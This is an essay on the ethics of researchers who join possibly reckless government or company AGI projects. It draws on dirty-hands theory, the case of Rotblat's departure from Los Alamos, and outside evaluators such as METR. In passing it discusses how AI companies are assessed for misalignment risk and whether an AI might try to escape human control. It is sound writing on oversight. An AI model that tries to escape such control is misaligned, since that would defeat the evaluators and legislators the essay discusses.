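Misplaced trust does damage even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose voters accept the project because respected names led them to think the danger was a tenth of what it is. Their agreement then does much less to justify exposing them to that danger. If Ben knew about their mistake and didn't correct it, he has wronged them, however well the project turns out.

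Suppose a funded project would have a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and Ana's joining raises the chance that Congress funds it from 60 to 61 per cent. If she did nothing else, the overall risk would rise from 1.20 to 1.22 per cent, an increase of about 1.6 million expected deaths. But if her tests also lower the danger of a funded project from 2 to 1.9 per cent, the overall risk falls to about 1.16 per cent. Her joining then makes the world safer even though it makes a reckless project more likely. That is a good justification if it was her reason for joining, but it lasts only as long as officials act on her tests.

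## Dirty hands and the researcher who joins anyway

Suppose Ana was right to join, because her tests lower the danger more than her presence raises it. She may still have helped mislead voters about how safe the project is. Philosophers who write about dirty hands think the best choice can still wrong somebody. Another view is that she has nothing to answer for, because she did the best thing she could.

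The phrase "dirty hands" comes from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a Communist leader with blood on his hands asks whether anyone can govern innocently. In *Political Action*, the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973) answered that he didn't think he himself could, and used two invented politicians to argue his case.

### Walzer's two politicians

Walzer imagines a decent candidate who ought to win an election but can win only by making a deal with a dishonest ward boss over school construction contracts. The candidate hates the idea. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he would never make such a deal, and he wonders whether he wants to win for the city's sake or his own. Walzer thinks he should make the deal if enough depends on the election, and that voters should want a candidate with scruples to be the one who makes it.

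The other politician has won office by promising to end a colonial war. He flies to the colony's capital, where rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day. A captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician has always said torture is wrong, and he still believes it, but he orders his men to torture the prisoner. On Walzer's account, he may have done exactly what he should, but he is also guilty of a moral crime. He can show he is still a good man only by admitting and bearing his guilt.

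A politician who made the ward boss's deal to get rich would simply have done wrong. Walzer also contrasts his leader with St Augustine's soldier, who is sad about killing in a just war. Augustine thought the soldier had done nothing wrong, so sadness was enough. The leader owes more because the prisoner had a claim not to be tortured, and the bombs did not cancel it. Philosophers call what is left over a moral remainder, which may be guilt, regret or a duty to make amends.

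Dirty hands also differ from what philosophers call a moral dilemma. C. A. J. Coady explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* that morality counts equally against both choices in such a dilemma, whereas a person with dirty hands had one choice that was clearly better.

| | Was it the best choice? | Did it wrong anybody? | A researcher's version |
|---|---|---|---|
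| Simple wrongdoing | No | Yes | She vouches for a reckless project because it pays well |
| Justified, with no wrong left over | Yes | No | She joins a careful project and misses her old job |
| Dirty hands | Yes | Yes | She makes a reckless project safer, but her name misleads voters |
| Moral dilemma | Neither choice was better | Yes, whatever she did | Joining and refusing would wrong people equally badly |

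### Three attitudes to what comes afterwards

Walzer found three accounts of how someone with dirty hands should live with it, in Machiavelli, Max Weber and Albert Camus.

Machiavelli told rulers they must learn "how not to be good". Walzer points out that this advice makes sense only if Machiavelli still thought cruelty and deceit were bad. In Machiavelli's view, a ruler who uses them well and founds a lasting republic wins glory, but good intentions earn him no credit if he uses them badly. Machiavelli did not say what a successful ruler should feel or do afterwards. A researcher who followed him would need to make the project safer, and could then enjoy her reputation without guilt.

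Weber, the German sociologist, thought a politician who does wrong to do good gives up his soul, knows it, and suffers for the rest of his life. Walzer wants politicians to feel something like this. But he distrusts the suffering, because the politician decides how much he should suffer and nobody else can check. Any guilt Ben feels about letting officials use his name does nothing for the voters who believed them.

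In Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian terrorists kill for a cause they believe in and then go willingly to their execution. Walzer finds this extreme but prefers it to the other two views he considers, because it makes people ask what penance would fit the crime. He compares it to civil disobedience, in which someone breaks a law for moral reasons and accepts the punishment. But hardly anyone punishes officials for wrongs they commit on the state's behalf, so they have to work out the penance for themselves or leave it to voters.

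If the AGI project succeeds, Ben can be relieved, but he will still have misled the voters. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty suggested that a terrible act is a crime only if the good it was meant to bring about never arrives. Walzer rejected this because a good result usually has many causes, some of them lucky.

### What a researcher would owe

The researcher has to say exactly what she did wrong before she can find a fitting penance. Ben misled voters if he let them think the project was safer than it is. He and Ana may also have helped impose a risk on people who never agreed to it, most of whom live abroad and have no vote.

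Campaigners who lose an ally when Ana joins may be bitterly disappointed, but she has probably not wronged them unless she promised to stay. Coady warns against treating every unpleasant compromise as dirty hands. His example is a politician who gives a ministry to a coalition partner instead of a better-qualified friend, which is painful for both friends but not immoral.

Ana's joining might be justified if it lowers the chance of catastrophe, and the people she exposes to risk would benefit too. Walzer's prisoner, by contrast, is tortured entirely for the sake of other people. Joining is therefore much easier to justify than torture. But someone who deceives people still owes them the truth, even after helping them. A doctor who lies to a frightened patient to get him into an ambulance may save his life, but she should still tell him the truth once he is safe.

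Ben also owes voters the truth before Congress votes, while it can still affect the decision. He should refuse honours, because accepting a medal or standing on the platform at the launch would strengthen the false impression he already has to correct. He could also give away his fee, as Carlo Musso did with his share of the money for attending executions.

Secrecy rules may prevent Ana from saying anything while she works there. If so, she owes testimony as soon as the law allows it, and she should keep whatever records she lawfully can to support it. Testimony that comes twenty years after the vote is a poor substitute for speaking at the time. She can do even less for people abroad, though she could press the government to share her test results with other countries that face the same danger.

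Coady adds that someone who pleads necessity should try to change the circumstances that made the wrong necessary, a duty that most writers on dirty hands overlook. He imagines a leader who inherits an unjust war and has to continue it briefly to end it well. That leader should afterwards change the policies and alliances that led to the war. Likewise, a researcher who says that a race with a rival country left her no choice should be trying to end the race, or her excuse will be unconvincing.

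### Whether a volunteer can have dirty hands

Walzer's politicians act for other people. The candidate's supporters have worked for him, and they can fairly complain if he loses because he wanted to stay pure. Nobody elected Ana, and Walzer thought that ordinary people probably have a right to avoid positions in which they might have to do terrible things. He compared this to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. Ana can therefore refuse the job without failing in any duty of office, but if she takes it, she can't say that an office forced her to.

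Ana's situation is more like the candidate's once she has joined, because she may then get an offer much like the ward boss's. Suppose she has become head of safety and wants a month's delay to investigate a possible flaw. The minister will agree if she stands beside him at a press conference and keeps quiet while he calls the project safe. If the investigation would probably uncover something serious, she may be right to accept, but she will still have helped to deceive everyone watching.

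Most researchers will have less power than that. The philosopher Victor Tadros has defended joining an unjust war to make sure it is fought with more restraint. Coady doubts that one recruit could restrain an army enough to make up for the wrongs she would have to commit or condone, since armies give their members little freedom to object. The same doubt applies to a junior researcher on a secretive project, though she would not have to kill anyone. A researcher who can delay a training run has a much better case for joining.

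Cécile Fabre, who writes on the ethics of spying, discusses a case that fits Ana better. A country planning an unjust war has no right to spy on its intended victim. But if its spies might discover that a target is civilian, and so get it spared, Fabre thinks they may be justified in spying and may even have a duty to do so. She thinks a "moral taint" remains because the country should not be planning the war. If the AGI project is reckless, Ana is in much the same position, reducing the harm done by something that should not be happening.

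Another reason to doubt that Ana has dirty hands is that she never means to mislead anyone. Aid agencies in refugee camps in the Congo found that armed groups were exploiting their food and medicine, so the aid prolonged the violence. Jennifer Rubenstein argues that these agencies have "spattered hands" rather than dirty ones, because other people's actions soiled them. Ana's hands are mostly spattered if officials boast about her tests without asking her. Ben knows why officials want his name and lets them use it, so "dirty" describes his hands better.

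In his later work Walzer allowed dirty hands only when a whole community's survival is at stake. An AI catastrophe would count, but a small reduction in its probability is harder to fit into his test. Walzer's leader expects the torture to reveal the bombs, whereas Ana might lower the chance of disaster from 2 per cent to 1.9. That would be a very weak reason to kill innocent people, which is the sort of act Walzer had in mind in that later work. But letting voters think too well of a project is much less serious, and closer to the ward boss's deal.

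### Acting with or without the voters' consent

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, complained that writers on dirty hands ignored the difference democracy makes. De Wijze quotes Thompson's dilemma for elected officials in *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*. If citizens consent to what an official does, she does not bear the guilt alone. If she acts without their consent, she commits a further wrong against democracy and makes it harder to judge whether her act was justified.

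If Ana and Ben tell voters that they think a state AGI project is reckless and have joined to limit the harm, and the voters' representatives fund it anyway, the researchers have deceived nobody and the voters share the responsibility. If officials keep those opinions secret, voters can't tell whether the researchers' work was worth the credibility they lent the project. In *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of Thompson's book on political ethics, Dobel (1988) reads Thompson as saying that the problem of dirty hands remains in full only when officials act secretly. If so, researchers should expect the problem to be worst on a classified project.

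Some critics think democracies leave no room for dirty hands. David Shugarman compared the idea of democratic dirty hands to a "free slave". On this view, if a democracy needs some deception, its legislators can approve it in advance, as they do for undercover police. De Wijze replies that emergencies can leave no time to consult anyone, and that officials have to protect their citizens even then. He is right about a bomb that will go off tomorrow, but a project that takes years to build leaves enough time for a debate in Congress. Officials therefore could not use his reply to excuse hiding what their safety staff think.

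Dobel thought Thompson was too quick to spread the guilt among citizens, because some of them agree to a policy only because they trust the person defending it. His example is Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who used his personal credibility to keep up support for escalating the Vietnam War. Dobel wanted more of the blame to stay with leaders who do this. By the same reasoning, Ben can't cite the voters' consent in his defence if they consented because of him.

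### Many hands

Suppose Ana's report on a new model mentions one result she can't explain. Her manager leaves that result out of a two-page summary. A press officer reads the summary and writes that the model passed its safety tests, and the minister tells Congress that it is safe. If the model later does serious harm, each of the four can say they played only a small part.

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) addresses the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to an outcome. Thompson argues that investigators can usually find more responsible individuals than organisations like to admit. He holds a person responsible if she helped to cause the outcome and was neither compelled nor innocently ignorant. He rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because it would also clear everyone who might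 have replaced her, leaving nobody responsible.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Investigators who ask who caused the disaster might find nobody whose fault was large enough, but if they ask who left out the strange result, they would find the manager, and they might also find that Ana saw the press release and let it stand. Anyone who knew that warnings regularly disappeared from summaries, and could have changed the procedure, is responsible too.

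To stop this happening again, Thompson would appoint people to find and correct such flaws in an organisation. They need to be independent but also know the organisation well, which is awkward because people usually learn how a place works by being close to those who run it. An AGI project would have the same difficulty, since the outsiders the public trusted most might not know where to look.

Ana might answer that press releases are not her job. George Ball, who argued inside the Johnson administration against escalating the Vietnam War, did not resign when he lost, and gave a similar reason, that his official responsibility was Western Europe. According to Dobel, Thompson accepts this excuse in most cases, but Ball was also a special adviser whom the president listened to on Vietnam. A head of safety has no better excuse than Ball if the minister's claims rest on her reputation.

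Thompson thinks people who fight a policy are less responsible for it than people who push it, so Ana's objections would count in her favour. He also thinks people remain responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. Abe Beame could not fairly be blamed for the harsh measures he took as mayor during New York's fiscal crisis, but he carried much of the blame for the accounting that had led to it, because he had earlier been the city's budget director and controller. If Ana resigns, she remains answerable for procedures she set up, which gives her another reason to testify about them.

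### Whether the lesser evil is simply right

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thought the idea of dirty hands was a confusion, and called his chapter *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (Nielsen 2007). As Coady reports his view, a person who has to choose between two evils should choose the lesser, and acts rightly in doing so. She may well feel guilty afterwards, but that doesn't make her guilty.

Nielsen is right that people can feel guilty for no good reason, and Walzer agrees. Some firing squads give a few members blanks, so that nobody knows whether he killed the prisoner. If the execution is just, Walzer is glad when this spares a man some pain. But a man might believe the prisoner is innocent and take part anyway, for some overriding reason. If the possibility of a blank comforts him, he can't have taken his belief very seriously. Ben will never know whether his name changed a senator's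 vote, but if he thinks the project is reckless, that uncertainty should not comfort him much.

The disagreement looks smaller in a simpler case. A woman takes her neighbour's car without asking, to drive an injured cyclist to hospital, and scrapes the door on the way. She was right to take it, and she owes her neighbour an explanation and a repair. Nielsen could accept this and still deny that she is guilty of anything. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, cites the philosopher W. D. Ross for a similar thought, that someone who rightly sets aside one duty for another may have to make up for it "somehow". So a researcher who agrees with Nielsen can deny that she is guilty, but she should still correct the record and testify.

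### Whether the idea flatters people who do harm

Hall (2026) argues in *Seductions of Power* that the theory of dirty hands is seductive because it presents politicians who do terrible things as martyrs who ruin themselves for everyone else. Officials say that something is necessary much more often than it is, and torturers commonly think of themselves as patriots. The story of the hidden bombs also leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice, such as officials holding the wrong man or people saying false things under torture. Hall thinks a responsible leader should be extremely suspicious of anyone who tells her that this time wrongdoing really is necessary.

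A recruiter for an AGI project could easily flatter a researcher by telling her that other people can keep their hands clean, but that she is needed inside the project. Weber thought vanity was the deadly enemy of good politicians, because power makes them feel that they have a hand on the wheel of history. Few jobs would give people this feeling more strongly than building AGI for a government.

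Hall is writing about senior politicians and violence, so his argument only partly applies to researchers. A politician who refuses to order torture is nearly always doing the right thing, whereas a researcher who turns down a safety job may be making a serious mistake. Hall also quotes Bernard Williams, who gave a reason to keep the idea of dirty hands. Williams thought that only politicians who recognise the moral wrong in such an act "have much chance of not doing it when it is not necessary". A researcher who has convinced herself that there is nothing wrong with joining will probably not notice when it is no longer justified. But if she talks about her dirty hands and has never corrected a press release, Hall's suspicion of her is fair.

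### The charge that refusers only want clean hands

People who join often say that those who refuse care more about their own purity than about anyone's safety. Williams (1981) took this charge seriously in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* but thought people made it too freely. He borrowed Glover's description of the alleged fault as "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue".

Williams argued that refusing to do something detestable is not self-indulgent in itself, even if the refusal has worse consequences. It becomes self-indulgent when the person is thinking mainly about himself, like a man who gives to enjoy his own generosity rather than to meet somebody's need. A researcher who refuses to join because she doesn't want to mislead voters is thinking about the voters. The charge of self-indulgence is fairer if she refuses because she can't bear to be the sort of person who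 works for the government.

It also matters how much a researcher gives up by refusing. Williams thought that a man who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty may be rash but is hardly self-indulgent, partly because he loses so much himself. A researcher gives up something for her principles if she turns down the best-equipped laboratory in the world, but very little if she never wanted the job and announces her refusal to admiring friends.

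People who join can be self-indulgent in the same way. Williams imagined a man who serves the general welfare by abandoning someone who depends on him, because he likes to think of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A researcher might leave a campaign that relied on her to join the project because she enjoys being the realist among idealists. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell which motive is at work, and Williams thought it wasn't easy to tell in one's own case either.

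### What refusing can leave behind

Suppose Ana refuses to join the project for good reasons. Her replacement approves a model she would have stopped, and it kills several hundred people. She knew something like this could happen, and the victims had agreed to neither the project nor her refusal.

De Wijze thinks that in a genuine case of dirty hands every available choice violates some important principle. Whether Ana's refusal violated one depends on what she owed the victims. If she had designed the only test that would have caught the flaw and kept it to herself, they could fairly blame her. If she was one of several good candidates and reasonably expected another of them to take the job, she seems to have done nothing wrong.

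Ana may still have something to answer for. Elsewhere, Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people would think less of him if he felt only what a bystander feels. Ana is less directly involved in the deaths than the driver was in the child's, since other people built and released the model. But she chose not to be there, and it would be strange if she read the news as though it had nothing to do with her.

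Ross's duty to make amends can apply to her as well. She could publish her tests for her replacement to use and advise him when he asks, even if she despises the project. She should also tell Congress what she thinks went wrong, since she is freer to do so than anyone inside. If she feels only relief that her name was not on the staff list, Williams's charge probably applies to her after all.

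## Ways of joining that endorse less

A researcher who joins a reckless project in order to limit its harm may owe voters a correction afterwards. She would have less to correct if she joined on terms that made her motives plain. She can set those terms most easily before she signs, while officials still want something from her and no secrecy agreement binds her.

### Explaining the decision in public

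A researcher who joins can start by publishing her reasons. Carlsmith published his essay about joining Anthropic on 3 November 2025, three days after leaving his old job and before starting the new one. He had already agreed with the company on what he could say once he worked there. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes about his own work, which is helping to design the character of its AI model, Claude. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He informally tells the company's communications staff what he plans to write about AI. If these terms stop him writing as much as he wants, he will count that as a strong reason to leave.

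Carlsmith also said he thought he was much more worried than most of his new colleagues about AI systems turning against people, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. He said he would not feel obliged to defend the company, or to speak out whenever he disagreed with it. Readers therefore can't treat his later silence as approval, or tell from it whether he has changed his mind since 2025.

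The readers who took Carlsmith's essay as a case against joining at least did not mistake his move for an endorsement. One of them complained that the passages in bold gave a very different impression from the rest. But Carlsmith's position is consistent, since someone can think that no company should be building superintelligence and still expect to do good by working at one that is.

More troublingly, one commenter thought that many Anthropic employees shared Carlsmith's views but that these views did not seem to guide the company's lobbying. Legislators probably hear from lobbyists much more often than they read long essays by employees.

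Paul Christiano, who had advised the British taskforce in 2023, gave a much shorter explanation when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three, and did not think the industry, OpenAI included, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour and results they could verify.

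Two months later, Christiano was still publicly disagreeing with the industry. Speaking as a private citizen in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argued that companies should pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Mermin thought in 1985 that no disclaimer could cancel the endorsement in a grant application, but a disclaimer can still reduce it for the people who hear it. Suppose legislators misread a recruit's motive and raise their estimate that a project is safe to 75 per cent, when 55 would be right. If her disclaimer reaches half of them and they believe it, the average estimate falls to 65 per cent, which removes half the unearned credibility. She could therefore achieve more by sending two sentences to every member of the committee that funds the project than by writing an essay that only her friends read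 to the end.

Officials who see the researcher's statement may withdraw her job offer or keep her out of important meetings. If the project is classified, she should publish before she signs, because government reviewers may have to clear what she writes afterwards. If the project's existence is secret, she can't announce that she has joined.

### Declaring a preference for a halt

A researcher can add that she would rather everyone stopped. Her wording matters, because it is easy to say something that nearly anyone could accept. One OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knew how to make it safe seemed really bad, and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Neel Nanda pointed out that someone could agree with this while opposing any government ban, or while expecting researchers to solve the safety problem in time.

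Another participant in that discussion suggested a fuller version, in which a researcher says that a coordinated stop would be better than the current race, that she would support one, and that she is working on safety in case it never comes. A legislator would then know how she would react if he proposed a treaty.

She could also sign a text that many others have signed, which makes supporters easier to count. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Carlsmith had not signed when a reader asked him, although he supported a global prohibition of the right kind. He was unsure how much public support a safe technology should need beyond ordinary democratic decisions. His hesitation was reasonable,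 but if everyone with a reservation stays off the list, outsiders will underestimate how many insiders want a halt.

Nate Soares recommended mentioning the preference as a friendly aside in every interview. Nanda expected that a company would probably stop letting someone who did this give interviews.

Secrecy limits public support for a treaty less than it limits the other measures, because a researcher can say she would like a treaty without revealing anything about the project. Officials might still object that a rival government could take her statement as a sign that the project would slow down first.

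### Conditions set before anyone accepts

Scientists set conditions for joining even the Manhattan Project. In early 1943 the army planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory, with the scientists as officers, and Robert Oppenheimer was willing to accept this. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected that military rank would hinder research and warned him that other physicists would not come. General Groves agreed to keep the laboratory civilian at first. Bacher then joined on the understanding that his acceptance would become his resignation on the day the army took over, which never happened.

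Rabi and Bacher wanted the freedom to do good physics and did not ask for a say in how the government used the bomb. But their success suggests that officials in a hurry will change even the basic organisation of a secret project to get the people they want.

Researchers who set conditions together can ask for more. Suppose a minister thinks that giving the safety team real power to pause training would hurt the project as much as losing three good researchers. He should turn down a single candidate who insists on that power and hire someone else, but he should agree if five insist on it together.

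Joint conditions also make the researchers' decision to join easier to interpret. If everyone knows that the five would join only a project with a power to pause, a legislator can infer from their joining that this project has one, even if he knows nothing about their motives. The power might later prove weak, so they should ask for something specific, such as written authority to stop a particular training run, rather than vague promises about a culture of safety.

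An official can break up such a group by offering one member a better job. On a secret project, the candidates may not know who else has an offer, and once they joined, they could not tell voters if the government broke its promise. They could reduce that danger by insisting that the government publish the conditions or that Congress write them into law.

### Deciding in advance when to leave

Bacher knew exactly what would make him leave. A safety researcher could write down, before she starts, that she will resign if managers overrule the safety team on two major training runs or take away its power to pause. This protects her against the gradual compromises that Arendt warned about. Hirschman thought complaints carried more weight when managers knew the person complaining might leave, so it may also give her more influence while she stays.

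Carlsmith was clearer about losing his freedom to write than about danger. He thought Anthropic might at some point need to drop out of the race, and a reader asked him what conditions would make that right. Holden Karnofsky had answered a similar question about what he would do if he ran an AI company. He would stop if there were clear signs that a very powerful AI was trying to do harm. In less clear cases, he could not name a test result that would settle whether to stop, because much would depend on whether other companies and governments would respond to a pause or dismiss it.

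That is a good reason for a company to keep some flexibility. A researcher can more easily judge whether she is still useful, because she can count how often managers have acted on her advice.

A fixed rule for when to quit could still make a researcher leave when the project needs her most. Officials who know the rule can also overrule her once and then behave well until she stops counting. If she wants someone to hold her to the rule, she would need to choose a colleague with the same clearance, preferably one who reports to a different manager, because a friend outside a classified project can't find out whether managers have broken the conditions.

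### Control over one's name

In 1985 Cornell required researchers who applied for Star Wars money to include a written statement with each proposal. According to Physics Today, they had to state that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use Cornell's name in publicity or promotion. The officials who might misuse Cornell's name received this statement before they funded the work, so they could not later claim they hadn't known the rules. MIT's provost, Francis Low, would accept research only if the contract did not restrict publication or access.

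A rule about publicity leaves gaps. An official who can't put Cornell in a brochure might still read its name from a list of contractors at a congressional hearing, or say that "leading universities" are taking part. A member of an AGI project's advisory board, like the invented Ben, should ask for a contract requiring officials to get his consent each time they use his name to defend the project, whether in a press release, a hearing or a closed briefing. Officials who want his advice give up very little by agreeing. If they withdraw the offer when he asks, he has learned that they mainly wanted his name.

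A researcher who stayed at her university could insist on Cornell's ban on classified work, which nobody at the secret core of a state AGI project could do. She might design safety tests, publish them and let the government use them. She would lend the project less credibility because she had not joined it, but she would not see its models or know whether anyone ran her tests properly.

### Pay that gives no stake in success

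A researcher who owns shares in the company whose models she judges may lose money if she decides a model is too dangerous to release. One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought refusing such shares was among the most basic precautions someone in his position could take. An Anthropic employee replied that his friends, his secure, high-status job and his wish not to hurt people's feelings probably biased him much more than his shares did. Carlsmith took the problem seriously but decided to accept shares. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his family and his own freedom, and said he might give the shares up later.

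Anthropic holds outsiders to a stricter standard. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators not to own equity in the company they evaluate.

Governments can keep researchers' pay independent of share prices more easily than companies can, because governments have no shares to give. American law also generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own investments. But if the project is a joint venture with AI companies, some of its researchers could still own shares in those companies. These researchers could ask for a salary that doesn't depend on share prices or deadlines, and publishing those terms would reveal no technical secrets.

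Refusing shares mostly costs a recruit money. Having less money may also make it harder to resign, which is one reason Carlsmith planned to keep his finances comfortable enough to leave. Refusing shares can even lend the project more legitimacy, because a recruit who gains nothing from its success is more convincing as an endorser. If she stays silent about her doubts, her lack of a financial stake helps to mislead people.

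### Assessors who work inside

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving what it calls employee-like access to staff of METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that there were six of them and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company supplies their equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

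Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. The company argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows that information to evaluators, who share evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

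These assessors fall between staff and outside critics. An assessor's job is to publish an opinion about a company's safety, so outsiders don't have to guess what her presence implies about it.

The right to publish is recent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms, which let Anthropic veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and they kept their conclusions. The terms had improved by the time METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) two weeks later. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but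 also thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, a finding that would be unwelcome to a firm seeking only reassurance.

An assessor's presence can still reassure people too much. METR's staff have tried to dispel the idea that they officially oversee all the leading companies and would tell everyone if something were badly wrong. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. He said METR had too few staff and that some of them were too close socially to employees of AI companies; an accountant with such close ties to a client would have to step aside. He also said Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

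The hardest objection to answer is that access can be revoked. An assessor who might lose her access next year has a reason to soften her criticism this year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges a similar weakness in a pilot with several companies. The companies had no right to approve the published report, but the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could also drop out without the public knowing.

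Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI takeover for many years, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. An AI assessor has to rely on her own judgement much more than an accountant, who can check a company's books against agreed rules. Cotra therefore wanted the evidence made public so that others could examine it.

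A committee of the British House of Commons has run into this difficulty. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," she wrote. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

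### Whether a state project could grant the same terms

A government could give assessors access through security clearances. Letting them publish would be harder, but Britain already accepts something similar. Its Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians, oversees the intelligence agencies. The prime minister can remove secret material from the committee's reports, but the committee must then say publicly that material was removed. This resembles METR's right to disclose redactions.

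Delay can do as much damage as redaction. The committee sent the prime minister its report on Russia in October 2019. The government did not clear it before the general election that December, and the public first read it in July 2020. Assessors on an AGI project would need a deadline after which they could publish whatever was not secret.

Congress strengthened the terms for American nuclear safety advisers after a scandal. In 1956 the advisers told the Atomic Energy Commission that they lacked the information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe. The Commission approved construction anyway and kept their advice from the public. The next year Congress made the advisory committee permanent and required it to publish its reports on reactor applications. The reactor was civilian, however, and Congress did not extend the same openness to nuclear weapons.

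A state AGI project will probably be closer to the weapons programme. Even so, officials could agree in advance that certain short statements will never be secret. Every three months, for example, the assessors might announce whether they had received the access they asked for and whether managers had overruled them on a serious safety question. Legislators would then know when to start asking questions, without the statements revealing more than very little to rivals.

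A state could do better than a company in two respects. Congress could give assessors fixed terms so that the people they criticise could not dismiss them, which would meet Gyges's objection about revocation. It could also require the project to show a committee of legislators everything it redacts, which Byrne had to request as a favour.

### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled a dinner that March at which General Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked Rotblat, as the Soviets were then America's allies and were doing most of the fighting against Germany. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the time he took charge of the project.

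Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. His reason for being at Los Alamos had disappeared, so he asked to leave. Security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets, most of which he could show to be false. The authorities let him go but asked him not to tell his colleagues why. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

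Rotblat left the project when his reason for joining no longer held, as a researcher with a good exit condition should, but his departure had hardly any effect on it. It might have led his colleagues to ask whether their own reasons for staying still held, but they heard only that he was leaving because he missed his wife.

In 1985 Rotblat tried to explain why other scientists had stayed on the bomb project. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. These scientists thought they could wait until after the test to discuss how to use the bomb. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to work against its further use once peace came. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide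 how to use their work.

He was describing other people's motives forty years later, and as the one who left he may have judged them harshly. But a safety researcher could easily repeat the first two groups' mistake of putting off their objections until an event that would make them much less useful. The bombing of Hiroshima came less than a month after the test in New Mexico.

### When resigning helps

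If a researcher's name helped to reassure people, she can withdraw that reassurance by resigning publicly. In the earlier example, she joins 30 safe projects and 10 unsafe ones, so her joining a project raises a legislator's estimate of the chance that it is safe, from 50 to 75 per cent. Suppose she later resigns from one in ten of the safe projects and six in ten of the unsafe ones. That is 3 safe projects and 6 unsafe ones, so a legislator who hears that she resigned over safety should lower his estimate to 33 per cent, well below the original 50.

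If he hears that she left for family reasons, his estimate barely changes from 75 per cent. A silent resignation like Rotblat's therefore leaves the project with its false credibility but without the person who was trying to earn it. If the project never announces her departure, it can keep benefiting from her name for years.

A resignation is also more convincing when the person stands to lose by it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Nobody could plausibly accuse him of speaking out for the money. OpenAI later let him keep the shares.

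The timing of a resignation matters at least as much as the reason. Parnas left his Star Wars panel within weeks of joining it, while Congress was still deciding each year how much to spend. A researcher who resigns before a vote on funding can change the vote. If she resigns after Congress has paid for the project and rival laboratories have closed, legislators may believe her but have far fewer choices left. She can still influence later decisions, but she can't undo what the project has already done. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Rotblat helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with them in 1995.

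Resigning also ends a researcher's influence inside the project, and her replacement may be worse. Before resigning, she could tell managers which problems would make her leave and set a deadline for fixing them. If the project is classified, she should agree with officials before joining on what she may say if she leaves, ideally including a sentence such as "I resigned because I think this project is unsafe." If officials won't agree to that sentence while they are recruiting her, she should not expect them to allow it when she leaves.
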